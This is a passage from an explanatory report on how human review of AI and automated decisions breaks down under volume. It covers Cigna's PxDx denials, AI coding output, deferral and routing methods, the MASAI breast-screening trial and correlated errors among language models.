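An organisation can also design its process so that review takes almost no time. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on Cigna's list of those for which it considered the test or treatment necessary. If it wasn't, the software sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files.

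At that speed, doctors spend 100 hours on 300,000 denials. At the invented office's 12 minutes each, they would spend 60,000 hours. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna (2023) called the media's portrayal of PxDx inaccurate. In its fuller reply, Cigna says the software only matches codes, uses no AI or algorithms, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company says it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. The check happens after the patient has received care, and a doctor whose claim fails can appeal or resubmit it with a corrected code.

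Cigna's points about how much harm the denials did are fair, and the capacity problem is the same whether or not the software counts as AI. But Cigna does not answer the criticism about time, because it says that its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match without saying how long they spend. If 1.2 seconds is even roughly right, this review was nominal, meaning that it existed on paper but could not have changed the outcome. One patient had to take a refused claim for a $350 blood test to an outside reviewer, who found seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals could have corrected only a small share of any mistakes.

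Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. A federal judge in California later decided part of the case in Cigna's favour but left the plaintiffs a limited way to continue (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In October 2026, a group of plan members asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

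### A company that doubled its output

The best record of what happens to review as volume rises comes from software development. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI coding tools, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline.

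The company's total volume rose further, to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, so the volume per reviewer roughly doubled. The company kept pace mainly by letting more work skip human review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

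The usual measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. A manager could easily conclude that the lost review had been unnecessary.

That might be true if the reviews that disappeared had rarely caught anything. The figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't support much more than that. The merge rate will also be high if reviewers approve changes without reading them, so it is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient. People revert a change only after noticing a problem, so counting reverts misses many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. A flat rate also hides growth in the number of errors, because if the same share of changes is faulty and volume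 triples, the number of faulty changes triples too.

He and colleagues studied one company with unusually generous access to AI tools, and they did not randomly assign developers to use them. Results from public code repositories are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that the human review rate for pull requests without signs of AI use stayed at around 80%. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%, though it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

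A benefits office that relied on its appeal rate could similarly fail to notice reviewers reading less and less of each file. Many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, so the share of refusals that end in a successful appeal could stay flat.

### Four ways to close the gap

The hypothetical office can reduce false flags, hire reviewers, shorten reviews or limit what enters review. Most of its review work comes from false flags, which account for about 312 of its 333 flagged cases. Reducing each tool's false-flag rate from 5% to 4.4% would bring the workload down to capacity, but waits would still grow because 100% of capacity would be in use. A rate of 3.6% would use about 85% of capacity, and a rate of 3% about 73%.

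These figures assume that the tools still catch as many unsound claims as before. The easiest way to reduce false flags is to make a tool flag only larger discrepancies, but it will then usually miss more unsound claims. To avoid this, the office would have to improve the tool or its data, for instance by correcting an address register that is months out of date, or drop a tool that adds many false flags and finds few unsound claims that the others miss.

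Hiring is more predictable. With 12 reviewers, the office would use about 93% of its review capacity, and with 13, about 85%. If it used ten tools, it would need 17 reviewers just to keep up. Naito argues that hiring only postpones the problem where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. The load can then grow by a percentage each year, while an institution adds staff at a roughly constant rate. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the problem by 2.6 years. He exempts settings where an institution controls its own caseload, such as diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, and hiring may well keep pace there. The invented office falls between these cases, since anyone may apply but most people have only one claim to make.

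Shortening reviews is the most tempting option because it needs no new staff or tools. Cutting each review from twelve minutes to nine would bring use down to 83%. If reviewers spend those three minutes opening four separate databases, a better screen would save the time without harming the applicant. But if they spend them reading the applicant's letter, the cut would remove part of the review the office set out to provide.

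AI output may not be quicker to check than human work. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than comparable changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, although He and colleagues found no such increase. Code differs from a benefit application, so these findings are only a reason not to plan on savings that nobody has measured. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, a commentary on office work, Tate and Yang describe experts who spend hours correcting a report that a colleague generated in minutes, and who sometimes let errors through because they cannot keep up.

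The fourth remedy, a cap, reverses the usual order of planning. Under Naito's proposal, an institution first sets the total time its reviewers may spend in a period and the depth of review it requires. Reviewers take cases in order, count a case as finished only after examining it to that depth, and carry the rest over. A high volume of cases therefore can't reduce the time each one gets, but the queue can still grow. With a cap of 3,600 minutes, the invented office would still add about 400 minutes of work to its backlog every day.

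To control the queue, Naito would also limit how many submissions each verified person can make. Software would score each submission's complexity by counting features such as pages and claims, and people submitting unusually long or complex work would have to spend extra time of their own. In his simulation, these measures postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. In most simulated cases, that advantage disappeared if submitters learned to get around the complexity score within about six years. The simulation used assumed ranges because no institution has tried the scheme, and Naito presents the scheme as a way to gain time.

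Limits on submitters make sense for a journal flooded with AI-written papers, but they would suit a benefits office poorly. More than nine-tenths of the office's review load comes from its own false flags, and Naito acknowledges that such burdens tend to fall on people with the fewest resources. The office should limit its tools' flags instead. If it can properly review 300 cases a day and its tools flag 333, it has to decide which 33 to delay or approve without review.

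## Choosing which cases a person examines

Each day, the hypothetical office has 33 flagged cases that nobody has time to examine. It should choose what happens to these cases (the default outcome) before deciding which cases to examine, because what a review can achieve depends on what would have happened without it.

### Paying, delaying or refusing by default

The office could pay the 33 applicants, refuse them or leave them waiting. If they resemble the other flagged cases, about two have unsound applications and 31 are entitled to payment. To compare the options, suppose that a wrong payment and a wrong refusal each cause a loss of 1,000, counting harm to the applicant as well as money. Like the office's other figures, these values are invented.

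| Default for the 33 unexamined cases | Result each day | Invented cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About 2 unsound claims paid | 2,100 |
| Refuse | About 31 entitled people refused | 31,000 |
| Delay | About 31 more entitled people join the backlog | Grows with the wait |

Refusing costs about 15 times as much as paying and would break the office's rule that only a person may refuse. An applicant with no income experiences a delay as a refusal for as long as it lasts, even though the office hasn't decided anything.

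Sometimes a short delay is a better default than paying. A bank that lets a fraudulent transfer through may never recover the money, while holding a genuine one for an hour usually does little harm. Organisations can also end up with a default that nobody chose, for example because the case software closes any file after 30 days without activity.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the office pays by default. A review then does good when the reviewer stops an unsound claim, and does harm when the reviewer refuses someone who was entitled. On average, its value is

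value = p × c × H − (1 − p) × e × F

where p is the probability that the case is unsound, c is the share of unsound cases that reviewers confirm as unsound, and H is the cost of a wrong payment. The second half covers the harm: e is the share of sound cases that reviewers wrongly refuse, and F is the cost of a wrong refusal. A review is worth doing if this value exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time.

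Suppose a 12-minute review costs 10, and reviewers confirm 75% of unsound cases and never refuse a sound one. About 6.5% of flagged cases are unsound, so reviewing a flagged case yields 0.065 × 0.75 × 1,000, or about 49, which is nearly five times the cost of the review.

If reviewers also wrongly refuse 5% of the sound cases they see, the loss per review is 0.935 × 0.05 × 1,000, or about 47. That leaves a yield of about 2 for a review that costs 10. The loss is this large because the flagged cases include 14 entitled applicants for every one who isn't. The review breaks even only if reviewers wrongly refuse no more than about 4% of sound cases. If a wrong refusal costs 2,000, reviewing at the 5% error rate does more harm than paying every flagged claim unread.

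The same reviewers would be very valuable if the default were refusal. They would approve 95% of the entitled applicants and 25% of the unsound ones, so each review would be worth about 870. If an office claims that its reviewers prevent a great deal of harm, that may therefore be true only because its default is bad.

### Ranking cases by probability and harm

Ranking cases for review requires considering both the probability that each is unsound and the amount at stake. Suppose one application has a 30% chance of being unsound and involves 400, and another has a 10% chance and involves 3,000. If reviewers confirm 75% of unsound cases and make no wrong refusals, reviewing the first is worth 90 and the second 225. If they also refuse 5% of sound cases, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant the full amount applied for, the values fall to 76 and 90, so the larger application still ranks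 first, but only narrowly.

Ranking cases also shows the office where to stop reviewing. With its original values and a 5% rate of wrong refusals, a review is worth its cost only when the case has at least a 7.5% chance of being unsound. The average flagged case is below that threshold, but some will be well above it. If a score could split the 333 cases into 100 with 16 unsound claims and 233 with the other five or six, reviewing the 100 would gain about 6,800 a day after paying for the reviewers' time. Reviewing the 233 would lose about 9,500, mostly through wrong refusals, so the office would do better to pay those claims without review, even if it had reviewers to spare.

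When time is short, reviewing one case means leaving another unreviewed, so a case that takes 40 minutes should produce more than three times as much benefit as one that takes 12. A ranking should also leave out cases in which the reviewer has no way to find the problem, or send them to someone else. Even if a payslip is very likely to be forged and the forgery would cause a large financial loss, a reviewer who can see only the payslip will probably approve it.

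### Confidence thresholds

The simplest routing method uses a tool's confidence. The tool gives each output a probability of being right, and the office sends every case below some threshold, say 90%, to a person. This assumes the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. It also assumes people do better than the tool on the cases where it is unsure.

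Choosing cases by low confidence misses the errors a tool makes with high confidence. For example, a tool that has fetched the payroll record of someone else with the same name may report a discrepancy with close to 100% confidence. Low confidence can also mean that the case is hard for people too. A blurred scan of a letter may leave the tool 55% confident and a reviewer not much more certain, so the review takes 12 minutes and does little to improve the decision.

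### Models trained to defer

Developers can train a model to defer some cases to a human reviewer. They train it on past cases for which they know both the right answer and what a reviewer decided. They penalise the model for its own mistakes on cases it keeps and for the reviewer's mistakes on cases it passes on, so it tends to pass on cases where the reviewer is likely to do better.

Suppose a tool is right 60% of the time on one kind of case and reviewers are right 62% of the time. On a second kind, the tool is right 75% of the time and reviewers 95%. A confidence threshold sends the first kind to a person before the second. A model trained to defer sends the second kind first, because review raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on that kind and by only two on the first.

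Without a limit, a model that sends a reviewer every case where the reviewer has an advantage, however small, could easily send one person 500 cases in a day. Some versions therefore limit the number of reviews to fit the time reviewers have. If the limit is 300, the model sends the cases where the reviewer's advantage is largest. More elaborate versions set a separate limit for each reviewer and match cases to individual strengths, so that someone who is good with self-employed applicants gets more of their cases.

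Choosing cases this way requires enough past cases with verified answers, which a benefits office rarely has, and reviewers who continue to perform as they did. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time on a mixture of easy and difficult files may do worse on a day of difficult ones, and a new reviewer has no record. Time limits also force the system to allocate the morning's cases without knowing what will arrive in the afternoon. The office can hold cases and allocate them in a batch, but then people wait longer for decisions.

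Deferral research usually assumes that the model can decide the cases it keeps. That assumption doesn't hold for systems like the invented office, whose tools are not allowed to refuse anyone. They can only apply the default to the cases they keep.

### Advice only where it is likely to help

Routing can also apply to advice, with the person deciding every case and the tool advising on only some. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) studies an arrangement in which an expert first makes an independent judgement, then may receive advice, and then makes the final decision. Advice can improve the decision only if it contradicts the expert, and resolving contradictions takes time, especially in high-stakes work. Advice that the expert will reject anyway takes up that time without improving the decision.

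Wolczynski and colleagues' method estimates how likely the advice is to be right compared with the expert, and how likely the expert is to accept it given how confident each side is. It withholds the advice if the expected improvement doesn't justify the disruption of interrupting the expert. A less accurate model can therefore be the better adviser if it is strong where a particular expert is weak. They tested the method on real data but partly simulated how people respond to advice, and found that it added more value than the usual kind of adviser.

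The method needs records of each expert's decisions, confidence and responses to advice, and these records will go out of date as the expert learns. It also favours advice that is convincing as well as accurate, which is risky if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, since a persuasive error is worse than one the reviewer dismisses. Reviewers may also start to assume the tool agrees with them whenever it gives no advice, even when it simply has nothing useful to add.

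### A second AI as checker

An office could instead have a second AI system check the first system's outputs, or the reviewers' decisions, and send a person only the ones that look wrong. This assumes that the checker detects errors that others missed and doesn't raise too many false alarms.

The second assumption often fails because real errors are rare. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, describe a test by Gertz and colleagues in which GPT-4 searched 200 radiology reports containing deliberately inserted errors. It caught 82.7% of them, taking a few seconds per report, while senior radiologists caught 89.3%. But on real reports, where errors are much rarer, only 6.3% of the alarms from a single-pass checker were correct. Splitting the work into extracting the facts, looking for errors and verifying each suspected error raised this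 to only 15.9%. Models newer than GPT-4 probably do better, but any checker has the same base-rate problem as the tools it checks.

A checker may also miss the same problems as the system it checks. *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* describes a week-long trial, run alongside normal care, in which AI systems wrote reports on 1,155 head and neck scans. A reasoning version of GPT-5 then chose which reports clinicians would review. The clinicians judged how urgent those cases were from the report and the reason for the scan, without seeing the images. If a report omitted a bleed, neither the checker nor the clinicians had much chance of finding it. GPT-5 was also one of the systems that wrote the reports, so some of its errors may well have coincided with the checker's.

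A checker is safer when it can add a review but not remove one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI read examinations after two radiologists who could not see its results. If the AI score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had passed it. If the AI fails, the patient still has two human readings, though false alarms take up time at the meeting.

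### The MASAI trial

The best test of routing has been in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, which is expensive and hard to staff. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a procedure in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read the images.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes a trial in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious areas on the image. When the system failed to produce a score, which happened in 0.8% of examinations in the interim analysis,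 the trial cautiously defaulted to standard double reading.

The score was useful for routing because, in the interim results, examinations with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. Radiologists read about 14 examinations in that group for each cancer found, compared with 212 at scores of 8 or 9 and about 5,000 at scores from 1 to 7.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with AI support in the full trial and 109,692 without, a reduction of 44.2%. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did not significantly increase false positives. The 44.2% refers to the number of readings, and the interim study had not measured how much time radiologists saved.

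Finding more cancers doesn't establish that a procedure misses fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below that limit. The result shows that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that AI support reduced interval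 cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial is good evidence for routing, but there are limits to how far other organisations can apply its results. A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial tested reducing two readings to one, not removing human reading altogether. The AI also marked suspicious areas as well as choosing the number of readers, and the marks may explain more of the extra detection than the routing does. Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the AI's scores because they expected this to make them more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. They also warned that reliance on the AI could grow over time and become harmful.

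A software update may also change the routing rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in the MASAI trial with a newer one, using examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. The share of cancers found at screening that received a score of 10 rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. A clinic that kept the same threshold after updating would therefore have a different routing rule from the one the trial tested.

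### Reordering the queue

Some tools leave every case in the queue and change only the order. Momin and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of such tools in radiology. Yi and colleagues report that, in this review, tools that reordered the worklist cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for those that only displayed a notice. At the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, according to Health Imaging, pop-up notices about possible brain haemorrhages had no effect on waiting times, while reordering cut the average wait from 15.75 minutes to 12.01. This is probably because a radiologist has to interrupt other work to act on a notice, whereas a reordered list presents the urgent scan next.

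Larger reported reductions in turnaround time may not come from reordering alone. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) found that turnaround time fell by 90.6% when eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital used an AI-ordered list of chest X-rays and reports drafted by the AI. It fell by almost as much for normal X-rays as for urgent ones, which reordering can't explain, because moving some cases forward delays others.

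When an AI tool reorders a queue, the cases it moves back include some in which it missed something urgent. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* reports a simulation in which ordering by AI, with no limit on waiting time, risked much longer delays for patients whose critical finding the AI had missed. With a maximum waiting time, the longest wait for a patient with a collapsed lung was 979 minutes, compared with 1,178 and 1,293 under the two alternatives.

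Reordering has a worse effect in an office whose backlog keeps growing. If the invented office holds flagged cases until someone reviews them, and always takes the most suspicious first, the 33 least suspicious cases each day are never reviewed, even though those applicants are the most likely to be entitled. An office that holds cases this way should instead give priority to people who are probably entitled and would suffer most from waiting. A maximum wait helps too, but the office can't review every case, so it also has to decide what happens to those that reach the limit unreviewed.

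### Sampling the cases that no tool flags

Doctors eventually diagnose many of the patients a screening programme misses, because those patients become ill. When a benefits office pays an unsound claim, usually nothing later reveals the mistake. On an average day the invented office has about 867 unflagged applications, of which about 2.4 (0.28%) are unsound. Reviewing all 867 would take 10,400 minutes, which is nearly three times the office's review capacity and about 72 hours of work for each unsound claim among them.

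The office should still examine a random sample of claims. This invented example assumes that the tools flag 90% of unsound claims, but a real office would have to estimate that figure. An office that examines only flagged claims can count its false flags, but it cannot estimate how many unsound claims its tools miss. If it retrains the tools on only the flagged claims, they will likely keep missing the same kinds of claim.

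Samples have to be larger than most managers would expect. If investigators examine 300 unflagged claims and find nothing wrong, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of unsound claims above about 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of drawing 300 sound claims is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The usual shortcut for finding this limit is to divide 3 by the sample size. At a 1% rate, the tools would miss nearly nine unsound claims a day and catch about 71% of all unsound claims instead of 90%. At the office's true rate of 0.28%, a sample of 300 would contain no unsound claims more than 40% of the time.

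A small daily sample works better than an occasional large one. At the standard 12 minutes each, fifteen cases a day would use 5% of the office's review time and add up to 300 cases in 20 working days. In a year of 250 working days, the office would examine 3,750 unflagged cases, of which about ten would be unsound. With so few unsound cases, the true rate could plausibly be half the estimate or nearly twice it. The office can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where it suspects misses, such as among applicants with incomplete payroll records, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall rate.

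Ordinary reviews aren't accurate enough for checking a sample of unflagged claims. If reviewers identified 75% of unsound claims and wrongly refused 5% of sound ones, a year's sample would produce about eight correct findings and 187 wrong ones. The office would conclude that 5% of its unflagged claims were unsound, when the true figure is 0.28%, and it would have refused 187 people it would otherwise have paid. Sampled cases therefore need a fuller investigation than the standard 12-minute review, and a second person should confirm any problem before the office acts on it.

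## Putting the outputs of several tools together

A reviewer in the hypothetical office sees six outputs for each flagged application and has to judge how much more suspicious an application is when two tools flag it instead of one. That depends mostly on whether the tools tend to make the same mistakes.

### What agreement between tools is worth

Suppose the office tries two new tools that both check for unsound applications of any kind. Each flags 80% of unsound applications and 5% of sound ones. As before, 2% of applications are unsound. These figures are invented, like the rest of the office's.

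Before any tool runs, the odds that an application is unsound are 24 to 1,176, or 1 to 49. A flag is 16 times as likely on an unsound application as on a sound one (80% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 16. That gives 16 to 49, a probability of about 25%. If the tools make their errors independently, a flag from the other tool multiplies the odds by 16 again, giving 256 to 49, a probability of about 84%.

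If the other tool runs and doesn't flag the application, the odds that the application is unsound fall instead. The tool leaves 20% of unsound applications and 95% of sound ones unflagged, so the lack of a flag divides the odds by 4.75. An application that one tool flags and the other passes has only about a 6% chance of being unsound.

The 84% depends heavily on the tools being independent. If the second tool merely repeats the first, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 25%, although the reviewer's screen looks the same. Real tools probably fall between these extremes. The table below varies only the overlap in the tools' false flags and assumes that they still find unsound applications independently.

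| Share of one tool's false flags that the other repeats | Chance that an application flagged by both is unsound |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 84% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 25% | 51% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 34% |

Overlap also changes the effect of the rule for combining flags. With two independent tools, an office that acts on a flag from either one catches 96% of unsound applications and wrongly flags about 115 sound ones a day. If it acts only when both tools flag an application, it catches 64% and wrongly flags about three a day. With two copies of the same tool, both rules catch 80% and wrongly flag about 59 a day, so the office gains nothing by buying the second copy.

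The office's six existing tools mostly check different things, which makes it harder to interpret a case that more than one of them flags. A mismatched address doesn't confirm a discrepancy in income. Someone who has just moved to another city for a new job could easily trigger both flags, and a reviewer who treats them as separate reasons for suspicion would be counting one ordinary event twice.

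### Where shared errors come from

Shared data is the most obvious reason several tools can be wrong together. If three tools read the same payroll file, an error in the file can produce three flags, even if the tools come from different suppliers and use different methods. One tool may also take its input from another. If a text-extraction tool reads 1,300 on a scanned payslip as 7,300, every later tool that relies on the figure will use the wrong income for the applicant.

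Tools from one vendor may share code, training data or rules for cleaning records. Even tools from different vendors may run on the same base model, a general-purpose model that each vendor adapts for a particular task. An office may not know this unless its contracts require vendors to disclose it.

The office can also cause its tools to share errors. If it trains several tools on past decisions in which reviewers wrongly refused many seasonal workers, the tools may all learn to flag seasonal workers. Some applications, such as one from a person who shares a name and date of birth with someone else, would also mislead almost any tool.

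### How often language models fail together

Most of the recent measurements of shared errors concern language models, which vendors increasingly use to read documents and summarise files. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, using more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions on each. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the 71-model leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

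Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but only by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. An office that replaces two mediocre tools with two excellent ones can therefore expect fewer errors, but the two tools may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

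Tools sometimes give the same wrong answer because the question makes that mistake easy to make. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this when comparing pairs of models. They used the other models in the study to estimate how strongly each question led models to the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, pairs still tended to fail together more than this estimate predicted.

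They also found that models whose answers to open-ended questions differed more in meaning were no less likely to share errors on the tests. A measure based on how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' texts predicted shared errors better. Average excess agreement fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Because the relationship was modest and even the least similar pairs had excess agreement above zero, an office shouldn't choose tools on this basis alone. But these findings are a good reason not to treat two tools as independent just because their reports read differently.

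A common way to express the cost of shared errors is the effective number of votes. If n tools have the same error rate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, then

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Averaging n independent votes divides their random variation by n. Averaging reduces the variation less when the votes are correlated, and the formula gives the number of independent votes that would reduce it by the same amount. As n grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ ρ. With a correlation of 0.36, even a thousand tools would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

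*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of language models to judge product labels and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes.

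These studies disagree about whether using different model families helps. *SynthAVE* reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so variety was useful there. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a similar advantage on one dataset, but on another, judges from the same family had slightly less correlated errors than judges from different families. Buying from several vendors is probably still sensible, but an office can't assume that this makes the tools independent.

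Studies also differ on whether a vote beats the best single tool. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed it because models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, though giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may also have contributed.

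None of these studies tested a system like the invented office's, where one tool matches addresses and another compares incomes. Tools with such different tasks may err on the same cases less often than two language models answering the same question, or more often if they all depend on one faulty register. The office has to measure how often its tools err together on its own cases.

### Testing for shared errors on past cases

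A team needs past cases whose right answers it knows, and it has to run the current version of every tool on all of them. The cases should include some that no tool originally flagged. Otherwise the sample overstates some kinds of agreement and leaves out cases that every tool missed.

Take 2,000 sound applications, on which each of two tools raises 100 false flags. If the tools erred independently, about five of those flags would fall on the same applications (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). Suppose the team finds 40. The second tool then repeats 40% of the first one's false flags, so two flags together mean a 40% chance that the application is unsound, instead of 84%. The correlation is

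ρ = (share both wrongly flag − product of the two false-flag rates) ÷ √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

where a and b are the false-flag rates. Here that is (0.02 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0475, or about 0.37. If the team had found eight shared false flags instead of 40, it could not conclude much, because chance alone would produce at least eight about one time in eight.

The team should do the same calculation for misses, using only unsound applications. If two independent tools each miss 20% of these, 4% would get past both. This part of the test is harder because unsound applications are rare. If 2% of applications are unsound, the office would have to investigate about 5,000 chosen at random to find 100. Past fraud investigations provide more examples for less work, but they include only problems that somebody noticed, so they probably make the tools look better than they are.

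The measure that Kim and colleagues used suits tools with several possible answers, such as one that sorts letters into ten categories. It is uninformative for yes-or-no flags, because two tools that are both wrong about the same application must have given the same wrong answer. For tools with many possible answers, a team should also compare the agreement with a baseline, as Tieman and Markou did, since a badly designed form might lead any tool to the same mistake.

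If the tools give probabilities, the team can subtract the actual outcome (1 for unsound, 0 for sound) from each probability and correlate the differences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) did this for three companies' models, now several generations old, on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. But some of that correlation comes from the measure itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. The team should therefore compare its result with the one it gets from a trivial tool that always gives the base rate.

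Past cases may not include the most important fault. The team can test for it by copying 200 old applications, attaching the wrong person's payroll record to each, and counting how many tools change their output. If four of the six do, the reviewer should treat flags from those four as one piece of evidence whenever the payroll record is in doubt. The team should repeat all these tests whenever a vendor updates a tool or the office changes a data source.

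### When one bad tool lowers trust in the others

Even if the office knows how reliable each tool is, reviewers may not judge each one separately. Psychologists distinguish component-specific trust, in which a person judges each tool by its own record, from system-wide trust, in which a failure in one tool changes the person's trust in the others.

In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice had participants fly a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults. An automated aid for each gauge advised them whether something was wrong. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. When one aid was unreliable, participants also relied less on the other, even if it was perfect. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) notes that the 2009 study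 had a small sample from one university, and that with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system.

Rice and Geels then used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an unreliable aid. They dropped the flying task and had the unreliable aid miss faults instead of raising false alarms, but the effect remained. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports a related four-gauge experiment with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but participants still treated the aids largely as one system.

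In the eight-gauge study, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) made one aid 70% reliable and the other seven perfect. The unreliable aid gave false alarms to some participants and missed faults for others. They measured compliance (acting when an aid raises an alarm) and reliance (taking its silence to mean that all is well). Both kinds of error reduced people's use of the perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more on both measures. This suggests that, in the invented office, a tool that raises many false flags could also lead reviewers to dismiss correct flags from a better tool.

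Rice and colleagues later asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and told some of them, chosen at random, that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust than the others in the masks, and also in the autopilot and other unrelated equipment. A survey that asked 120 people about a rental car, and told only some of them that the fuel warning was faulty, had a similar result. Both studies collected opinions about imaginary trips, so they are weaker evidence of what people would do than the gauge experiments are.

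Later evidence is less consistent. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues with 13 experienced active and retired US fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios, monitoring four drones for errors and choosing one to strike a target. One drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios, but the pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly. Giving the drones different names and suggested capabilities made no clear difference either.

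The pilots' experience may explain why they judged each drone separately, and reviewers who have used the same tools for years might judge each tool separately too. But the study had only 13 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons called for replication.

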